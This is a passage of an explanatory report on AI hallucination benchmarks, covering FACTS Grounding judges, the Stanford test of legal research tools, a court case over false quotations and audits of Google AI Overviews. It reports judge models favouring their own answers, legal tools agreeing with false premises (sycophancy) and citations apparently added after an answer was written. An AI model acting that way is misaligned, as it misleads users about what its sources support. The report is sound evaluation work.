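FACTS Grounding also has its judges check whether each answer deals with the request, to stop models from scoring well with safe but empty answers. For instance, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter should get no credit for replying only that the company faced challenges. An answer fails this eligibility check if all the judges agree that it doesn't deal with the request. The check lowered most scores by one to three points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

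Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every answer, and the benchmark averaged their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental came first with 83.6%, and the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview came last with about 62%. On the public examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 86.4% of the leading model's answers, while GPT-4o accepted 77.4%. Models also rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, which is why the researchers used judges from three companies.

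Google DeepMind (2025) released a second version of FACTS Grounding in December 2025, as part of a wider set of tests. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the same documents and requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judges' prompt. The scores below are for some of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
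|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

The most recent score found for this test is GPT-5.2's 76.17%, which led the board in March 2026 according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko.

The top score is lower than in 2024, but much of the drop comes from the change of judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects developers' self-reported results, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently under the old judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% under the new judges.

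Cheng and colleagues compared old and new judges on the same 320 answers, 68 of which people had found ungrounded. The published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (old) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 33 | 42 |
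| GPT-5 (new) | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch more than twice as many ungrounded answers but also reject more good ones, and both changes lower scores.

Because a model's score is the average of the two judges' verdicts, their average error rates can go into the correction formula. Sensitivity is 0.58 and specificity 0.78. A model whose answers were all grounded would therefore score only about 78%, so the leading scores of 74% and 76% are already close to the most that these judges would award. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 25.8% of examples, and the formula turns this into

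(0.258 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.58 + 0.78 − 1) ≈ 0.11.

The share of its answers with an unsupported claim may then be closer to a tenth than a quarter. Some of the failures were ineligible answers rather than unsupported ones, which would lower the estimate further.

This estimate is sensitive to small errors. Dividing by 0.36 nearly triples any error in the observed rate, and a specificity of 0.80 instead of 0.78 would raise the result from 11% to about 15%. For o3, which failed on 63.8% of examples, the formula gives more than 100%. The judges' error rates on o3's answers must have differed from those on the 320 test answers, unless many of o3's answers were ineligible. As with FaithJudge, error rates measured on one set of answers don't apply to every model.

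The ranking is also less neutral than before. The judges are now all Google or OpenAI models and no longer include a Claude model. Google's models take three of the top four places. If judges favor their own family's models by around three points, as in the first version, that could not explain the twelve-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, but it could easily reorder models with close scores.

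Reasoning models perform less uniformly here than on Vectara's test. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are at the bottom, below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which also reason, are near the top. On both benchmarks, a newer model isn't necessarily more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scores five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scores almost twenty below GPT-5.

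### A high score without any passages

A faithfulness score can be wrong in a more basic way if the evaluator doesn't check what the model received. In a biomedical study from May 2026, a system that was given no passages scored 0.978 for faithfulness, so the score can't have measured faithfulness to passages. A scorer may produce such a number if it compares the answer with a reference answer or with text that another system retrieved, or if it counts statements as faithful when there are no passages to contradict them. A model with good parametric memory would then score well without any passages.

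The benchmarks above avoid this problem because every model receives the document that the judge uses. In a full retrieval system, where the passages vary by question, an evaluator can test for the problem by withholding the passages and scoring the answers again. If the score stays high, it measures something other than support from the passages.

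## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Models tested on FACTS Grounding or Vectara's leaderboard are given their documents, but a legal research tool has to find its own in a large collection of court decisions and statutes, some of which are no longer good law. Several companies began selling such tools in 2023 with promises that they would not hallucinate. The main independent test, in 2024, found false or wrongly sourced statements in 17% to 33% of their answers. The companies have since replaced those products, and there is much less evidence about the new ones.

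### What the companies promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In May 2023, Jeff Pfeifer of LexisNexis said in the ABA Journal's *LexisNexis announces new generative artificial intelligence platform* that no generative AI platform was "hallucination-free". But that October, LexisNexis (2023) launched Lexis+ AI, which it said had "hallucination-free linked legal citations".

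Casetext built an assistant called CoCounsel on GPT-4. It instructed the system to answer from passages in its legal database or not at all, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million and released its own tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, in November 2023. The company claimed that its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said in an interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

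These promises depend on what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis meant that clicking on a citation opens a real document. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, would pass that test. Dahn explained that his company rarely saw "a made-up case name or a made-up statute", according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Neither promise rules out citing a real case that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to.

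### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions. They preregistered the study by filing the questions publicly before running the test, so they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
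| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

The researchers pasted each question into three products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research could search court decisions and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, like Westlaw a Thomson Reuters product, could search only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without searching any documents.

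People with legal training then graded every answer by hand. The study illustrates its labels with the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Accurate |
| Yes, with no source | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
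| No | Hallucinated |

The labels follow a legal standard, so an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled decision counts as hallucinated. A true statement with no citation is labeled only incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

To check the grading, a fourth person labelled 48 of the answers again, using only the written criteria, and agreed with the first label on 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement that would occur by chance:

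kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The result was 0.77, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 37% of answers. The labels are fairly reliable, but about one in seven is open to dispute.

The last column below gives hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined, calculated from the published percentages.

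| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error on these hallucination rates is about five or six percentage points, so Westlaw's tool clearly did worse than Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool.

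All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. However, direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may also favor the legal tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". This instruction made the answers easier to compare, but it probably also discouraged GPT-4 from abstaining.

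Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more partly because its answers were longer, at an average of 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Suppose that errors occur independently and that Lexis+ AI makes them at a constant rate per word. If 21% of its complete answers contain an error at 219 words, then the share at 350 words would be

1 − 0.79^(350/219) ≈ 0.31.

The actual figure for Westlaw's tool was 44%, so length might explain a little under half the gap. Length cannot explain the errors of Ask Practical Law AI, whose answers were the shortest, at 175 words.

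The tools hallucinated on every type of question. They were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which they often corrected, and less accurate on the kinds of questions lawyers ask in practice.

### An overruled rule, an invented judge and a missing paragraph

In one answer, Lexis+ AI stated that police may make a limited search of a car without a warrant if the driver cannot produce identification. This rule comes from a California case known as *Arturo D.*, but the answer cited *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* on this point. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a real case that was still good law and held the opposite. Magesh and colleagues call this type of error inapplicable authority, in which the tool relies on a source that does not govern the question because a court has overruled it or because it applies in another place.

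In another exchange, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. The likely cause was naive retrieval, in which a search matches words but doesn't find a legally relevant source. The plaintiff was named William Luther, and the short order used the word "judge" nine times, so its embedding was probably close to the question's. The model then followed the question's false premise and attributed the order to Wilgarten.

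Westlaw's tool generated an answer saying that a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain filing deadlines "jurisdictional", which would mean that a court has no power to hear a late claim. The rule contains no such paragraph. The idea seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy decision that the tool had retrieved, and a 2004 Supreme Court ruling probably made that decision invalid.

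Other errors were simply misreadings. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court wrote that the company behind the online game *Second Life* had announced it would recognise players' rights in their digital creations. Westlaw's tool reported that the court itself had recognised those rights. The study calls this a reasoning error.

The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which passages the model received, so their diagnoses are partly inference. A single faulty answer can also have several causes.

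| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers. Multiplying them by the hallucination rates gives the share of all questions that each cause affected. Naive retrieval contributed to errors on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw's tool, and inapplicable authority to errors on about 6% and 8%. Reasoning errors affected about 5% of questions for Lexis+ AI but 20% for Westlaw's tool. The two searches caused errors about equally often, and nearly all of the difference between the tools came from what the model did with the documents.

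Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes took a statement from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software wrote the answer first, added citations afterwards (post-rationalisation), and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the filter left the bad law in the answer but removed the citation whose flag would have warned readers. Readers then had no source to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

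### The dispute over the study

The first version of the study, released on 23 May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Critics objected that it compared a general research product with a library of practical guides. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes a question based on the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI answered that she dissented because of her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at a law firm, put the same question to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which correctly answered that she had not dissented.

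Thomson Reuters argued that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers tested the tool between 23 and 27 May. The company's objection was fair, but the Westlaw tool hallucinated twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The Westlaw tool also drew on Casetext's technology, as the company confirmed in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024).

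Dahn then published a reply for Thomson Reuters, writing that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior one had settled disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. He also noted that the product's homepage had always included a warning about occasional inaccuracies.

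The gap between 90% and 42% is partly due to the Stanford figure counting incomplete answers as failures. It may be fairer to compare the 10% of answers that Thomson Reuters found inaccurate with the 33% that the Stanford researchers found hallucinated. Easier questions could explain much of that difference, but outsiders cannot check because the company's reply includes neither the questions nor the graded answers. Magesh and colleagues released half of their questions, with the tools' answers and the labels, and kept the other half for future tests.

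Pfeifer objected that the researchers had never contacted LexisNexis and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. He added that it had released an improved version in late April, after the tests. LexisNexis nevertheless publicised the first version of the study as a victory over its rival, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

In the published paper, Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, since only the companies know what lawyers ask. The researchers chose difficult questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled or changing, and because they wanted to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination. The sample is good enough for that test, because even a rate several times lower would contradict a promise of no hallucinations. The results do not contradict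 LexisNexis's narrow promise about links, although the paper mentions a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025.

### Tests since 2025

The products in the Stanford study are no longer current. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* cautions readers of the results that LexisNexis released an assistant called Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. More generally, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that independent tests of legal AI appear slowly while the products change fast.

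Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a report from a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three smaller legal tools with ChatGPT and with lawyers who were not allowed to use generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, and Vals AI later discarded one. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

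| | Overall score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage (legal tools), and ChatGPT | 74% to 78% | 78% to 81% |
| Lawyers | 69% | lower than every AI product |

The legal tools were barely more accurate than ChatGPT, but they scored six points higher on average for their sources. The lawyers lost marks partly because their shorter answers left out some of what the reference answers contained, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products.

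Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer with minor mistakes or omissions could still earn two. An average accuracy score of 80% could therefore mean that 80% of the answers were flawless and 20% worthless, or that 40% were flawless and 60% had minor faults. This means the report gives no hallucination rate to compare with the Stanford figures. Graders also gave partial credit to some answers that ChatGPT produced from memory, without a source, when it could not find a particular judgment or law.

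The questions were easier for a search system than many real ones, because each named the jurisdiction to search. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders are missing from these results. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A company with poor results has more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may be better than the market's as a whole. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

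*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), another Stanford study, does cover the two leading companies, but only for one specialised task. Both sell a feature that surveys the laws of all fifty states. The study tested these features on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, using a compilation by government lawyers as the answer key.

| Tool | Correct answers | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases that it found |
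|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI (Protégé) | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best ordinary RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, the researchers' own tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Guessing would get about half of the questions right. Westlaw's tool reported many laws that were not in the answer key, while Protégé missed most of the laws in it. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes for Alaska and cited unrelated sections of the law. Protégé left Alabama off its list of states, although Alabama has such a law.

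The answer key had gaps too. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors, they found that the government lawyers had missed many laws, and STARA's score rose nine points to 92%. They did not make the same check for the commercial tools. If every correction had also favoured Westlaw's tool, its score would have risen by the same amount, to about 67%. Protégé would probably have gained less, because it rarely answered yes. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background that they gave the other tools.

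These scores measure accuracy, and missing a law is an omission rather than a false claim about a source. No independent study appears to have published a hallucination rate for either company's current general research assistants.

Tests of systems built by researchers give some idea of what newer models can do. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli) covers eight such systems, which answered questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The best one paired GPT-5 with a keyword search. On data protection, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but because its answers averaged 18 claims, 20% of the answers contained at least one such claim. On the civil code, where answers were shorter, 8% did. GPT-5 evidently did not make up for a less suitable search, since the share of affected answers rose to 36% on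 data protection and 22% on the civil code when it used an embedding-based search instead.

### False quotations in *United States v. Farris*

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit considered a brief that Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, had drafted with CoCounsel. Howe represented a man convicted of drug offences, and the appeal concerned a sentencing rule that increases the recommended punishment for leading others in a crime.

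The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, which were the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and two earlier decisions of the same court. All three sources are real. The judges looked for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up between sources was unlikely.

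The brief also misstated both decisions. It claimed the court had reversed an increased sentence in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court set aside an increase, but only because of how the lower court had counted the participants. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, yet the defendant had admitted being a director and supervisor.

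Howe said that a staff member had uploaded case documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on it for six hours. He accepted that the software had produced the false quotations and that he had failed to check them. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. It warned that lawyers must verify the output even of tools from trusted legal companies, citing Magesh and colleagues.

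The brief shows that the kind of error found in 2024, a false account of a real source's contents, could still reach a court from a product released in August 2025. One brief cannot show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, and the court did not test the software. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis tools had the same problem and often cited cases that "do not stand for the principles" attributed to them.

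Court records probably understate this kind of error. An invented case is easy to expose because nobody can find it, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it held the opposite of what was claimed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 decisions worldwide that involve material fabricated by AI. Most concern people who represent themselves, and Afane and colleagues note that the incidents reported by the time of their study came largely from general chatbots.

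The vendors now build some checking into their products. LexisNexis' *From Chat to Work* describes a feature that checks whether each cited case exists, whether it is still valid and how later courts have treated it. This should catch invented cases and many overruled ones. It would not be enough for a brief like Howe's, which cited real cases but misstated what they said. Software could find the false quotations by searching the cited source for the exact words. Checking the description of a holding is harder, because it requires the legal reading that the tools got wrong in the Stanford test.

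## Google's AI Overviews: two audits from 2026

About 2.5 billion people a month see AI Overviews, the written answers that Google places above its search results. Two academic audits in 2026 compared overviews with the pages they cite and found very different rates of unsupported claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in overviews on trending searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 43% of cited statements on health questions lacked support. Much of the gap probably comes from what each audit counted.

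### How Google builds an overview

A customised version of Gemini writes the overview, working with Google's ordinary ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Google tells website owners that the method is RAG. The model first generates several related searches, a step called query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might search for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

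Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that overviews are designed to show only information that high-quality web results support, and that they therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the ways other systems might. It promises even stricter standards for sources on health and money.

Google doesn't publish the text Gemini receives, so outsiders can't directly test whether an overview is faithful to it. A fact may come from the Knowledge Graph or a live weather feed, with no matching sentence on any cited page. The audits therefore test whether the cited pages support the overview. Readers can check this themselves, though it reveals less about Gemini.

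The two audits also tested different models. The first ran in March and April, and the second in September. Gemini 3 had become the default for overviews on 27 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and Google announced a move to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May (McGill University's *Experts*, 2026).

### 98,020 claims from trending searches

Every day for 40 days, Xu and colleagues collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States. They ran 55,393 searches in 19 categories, each in a browser with no history. About half were about sport. Google showed an overview for 7,583 searches (13.7%). It did so for 65% of the searches phrased as questions and under 10% of the rest. The researchers saved each overview and downloaded the pages it cited, typically eight.

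Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, then split each overview into atomic claims. Its instructions were to replace pronouns with names, remove duplicates and leave out opinions and advice. An overview about the 2026 American football draft, for example, produced 13 claims, including ones about the city, each round's starting time and the channels showing the draft.

In a second step, Grok received the claims with the full text of every page the overview cited and gave each claim one of five labels.

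| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars end at about 10:30 pm, when the pages give only the 2025 finishing time and the usual length | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024, when one page gives 2023 and another 2024 | 1.4% |
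| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page addresses the claim | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on AXS, when the pages name only other sellers | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0%. Of all claims, 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers retrieved.

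Two annotators checked both steps. In 100 overviews, they found fault with only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims, but the extraction had missed 273 facts, so about a sixth of the facts never reached the verifier. In the football example, the list of claims omits ESPN, one of the channels named in the overview.

For the second step, they checked 20 verdicts with each label and agreed with 98 of the 100. All 60 unfavourable verdicts were right, so when the verifier flags a claim, the pages it read almost certainly don't support it. The check is much weaker evidence about errors that the verifier missed. One of the 20 "clear" verdicts and one of the 20 "vague" ones were too favourable. If one in twenty of all the favourable verdicts were for unsupported claims, the rate would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5%, and samples of 20 are too small to rule out a larger correction.

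Other problems inflate the unsupported rate. The researchers didn't download pages from social media and video sites, which account for 14% of the links. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is too generous, because support from a Facebook post wouldn't remove a contradiction on another cited page. If the pages supported only the omitted claims, the rate would fall to about 6.7%.

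Pages that change by the hour also cause false alarms. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because the weather pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them.

Of the 7,491 overviews that the researchers could check, 3,141 had support for every claim. The other 58% contained at least one unsupported claim. That share would be 78% (1 − 0.89^13) if every overview had the average of 13 claims and each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported. Unsupported claims evidently cluster, with about 2.5 in each affected overview. The true share of affected overviews could be above 58% because of the missing facts or below it because of the unread pages.

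Repeating a search may also produce a different answer. When the same query produced an overview on two dates, the text was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons and the set of links in 0.24%. Individual overviews can change in this way even if the average rate stays stable.

### Reliable publishers and unsupported claims

Google's argument for the design of AI Overviews relies on the quality of their sources. Xu and colleagues scored publishers from 0 to 1 with an index that combines expert and crowd ratings, which gives Reuters 1.0 and Facebook 0.41. The pages cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results. The first three results, however, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources.

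The researchers conclude that source quality and support for claims are largely independent. This may be because a publisher's score reflects its general reliability, not whether a particular page contains a particular detail. The Tarn Street library's website is a good source on the library, but it doesn't name the architect. An overview can also cite an excellent newspaper for something it never printed, or accurately repeat what a poor blog says.

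However, the paper gives no correlation between source scores and support, and its figures by category are weak evidence that the two are related. The five best-supported categories (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) all had above-average source scores. Three of the worst-supported categories (jobs and education, technology, and shopping) had below-average scores. Those three also included searches for live information, such as school closures, so the pattern doesn't establish a relationship. The claim that source scores and support are independent needs a better test before anyone concludes that improving the sources would not help.

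### 24,060 statements about health

Between 16 and 18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, each with marking criteria written by physicians. The questions had a median length of 31 words, and Google showed overviews for 96.4% of them.

Google attaches citations to each paragraph or bullet point, so the researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. They could include only half of the statements in the support rate.

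| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited and not supported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, but with an unreadable page and no support on the readable ones | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The judge was HallOumi, an open classifier with 8 billion parameters from the company Oumi. For each statement, it read the cited pages in overlapping chunks of 1,600 tokens. A sentence passed if the classifier gave at least a 50% probability that some chunk supported it, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. Of the 12,175 scorable statements, 47.1% passed.

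HallOumi was stricter than the human coders. They labelled 100 statements and considered 67 supported. HallOumi marked 51 of those 67 as supported and rejected 30 of the other 33. Correcting for these error rates with the formula used for the benchmark judges raises the estimated share of supported statements to 56.7%, leaving about 43% unsupported. The margin on the unsupported share is wide, from 31% to 55%, because the correction rests on only 100 labels. Only one coder judged each statement.

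In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for it recommended this.

Leaving out statements with unreadable pages biases the support rate upward, because such a statement was counted if a readable page supported it and dropped if none did. Before the correction for classifier error, the support rate would be 39% if all 2,618 dropped statements were unsupported and 56% if all were supported.

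A quarter of all factual statements have no citation, which is a separate failure because the reader has no link to open. Citation recall counts these statements as failures. By that measure, even after the correction, citations support only about 40% of the scorable and uncited statements combined.

No sources appeared in 17.6% of overviews on questions that the researchers classed as high-risk, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. The difference was much smaller among short questions, at 7.5% and 4.3%, so question length explains a good part of it.

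Agnoli and colleagues also found that the pages cited in overviews were slightly weaker than Google's top five results on four of six measures, such as whether a page discloses its funding. Xu and colleagues' finding seems to contradict this, but they compared the overviews with the whole first page of results. The difference they found almost vanished when they used only the top five.

### What physicians expected

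Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the answer in each overview against the physicians' criteria, usually about 12 per question. Each criterion either adds points for something a good answer should contain or subtracts points for a false or dangerous claim. In earlier gradings, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another.

The overviews earned 38% of the available points. They scored 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness, and they lost even the accuracy points mostly because content was missing. The low completeness score is partly unfair, because the criteria were designed for chat assistants that write longer answers.

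For 2,065 questions, physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. 22% of the overviews for these questions made at least one such claim. In a more general check for factual errors, 93% of the overviews checked passed, but 28% of those that passed still made a specific error that physicians had warned against. The overviews did much better on emergencies, recommending care with the right urgency 95% of the time.

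An overview's accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation with how well its citations supported it (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Overviews without citations scored 40%, and those with citations scored 39%.

Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations. The retrieved pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, Gemini may answer mostly from parametric memory, or the system may add citations after writing the answer. The last two would fit the post-rationalised citations that Wallat and colleagues described. But the audit can't show which explanations are correct, because nobody tested whether removing or changing the sources changed the answers.

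The way the scores were measured could also explain much of the result. The rubric mainly penalises what an overview leaves out, while the support rate covers only what the overview includes. Each support rate is also based on only about four statements, judged by a classifier whose labels differed from people's on 19 of 100. This noise hides weak relationships, so the true correlation may be larger. Even so, the result shows that a high support rate on this test does not indicate whether an overview meets physicians' standards.

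### A third audit and Google's reply

Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, ran its own audit at the request of *The New York Times*. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the test, which used SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions with known answers. Oumi searched for all the questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. It could assess 1,609 of the February overviews.

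About 91% of the overviews in Oumi's audit contained the correct answer, but only 67% of their claims had support in the cited text. 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. Between 52% and 61% contained an unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues found a similar share, 58%, in overviews on trending searches, although claims in Oumi's audit were three times as likely to be unsupported. The shares are similar because the overviews on trending searches were longer, with about 13 claims each compared with about three in Oumi's audit.

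With the newer model, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94% on 158 questions that Oumi could compare. The share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim also rose, from 37% to 56%. The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers. In Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158 overviews, which makes them about 42% and 60% of the correct ones.

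The article describes one error in which Google misreported a good source and another in which it chose the wrong year from poor ones. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one had no date, another was inexact and the third gave both years.

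Google rejected Oumi's audit, with spokesperson Ned Adriance objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results on a version of the test that Google itself corrected. Wrong reference answers can affect the accuracy figure but not the support rate.

The objection about realistic searches is stronger. It applies to Oumi's quiz-like questions and HealthBench's long ones, but much less to trending searches that people had typed. Even for those searches, about 5% of claims were unsupported on the most generous reading, which is hard to reconcile with a system meant to show only supported information. Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to either academic audit.

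Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building models like HallOumi, which it used as the judge. It used an unreleased version and reports checking the model's verdicts by hand on only a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews.

Other tests in 2026 looked more at the content of overviews than at their citations. An audit of questions about baby care and pregnancy, cited by Agnoli and colleagues, found that the vast majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026) reports on Australian research into that problem. Overviews can also faithfully repeat a false page. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming he had won an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and within a day Google was listing him first among technology journalists who excel at the sport.

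### Why one audit finds 11% and the other 43%

The two academic audits differ in almost every choice that affects the rate.

| | Trending searches | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
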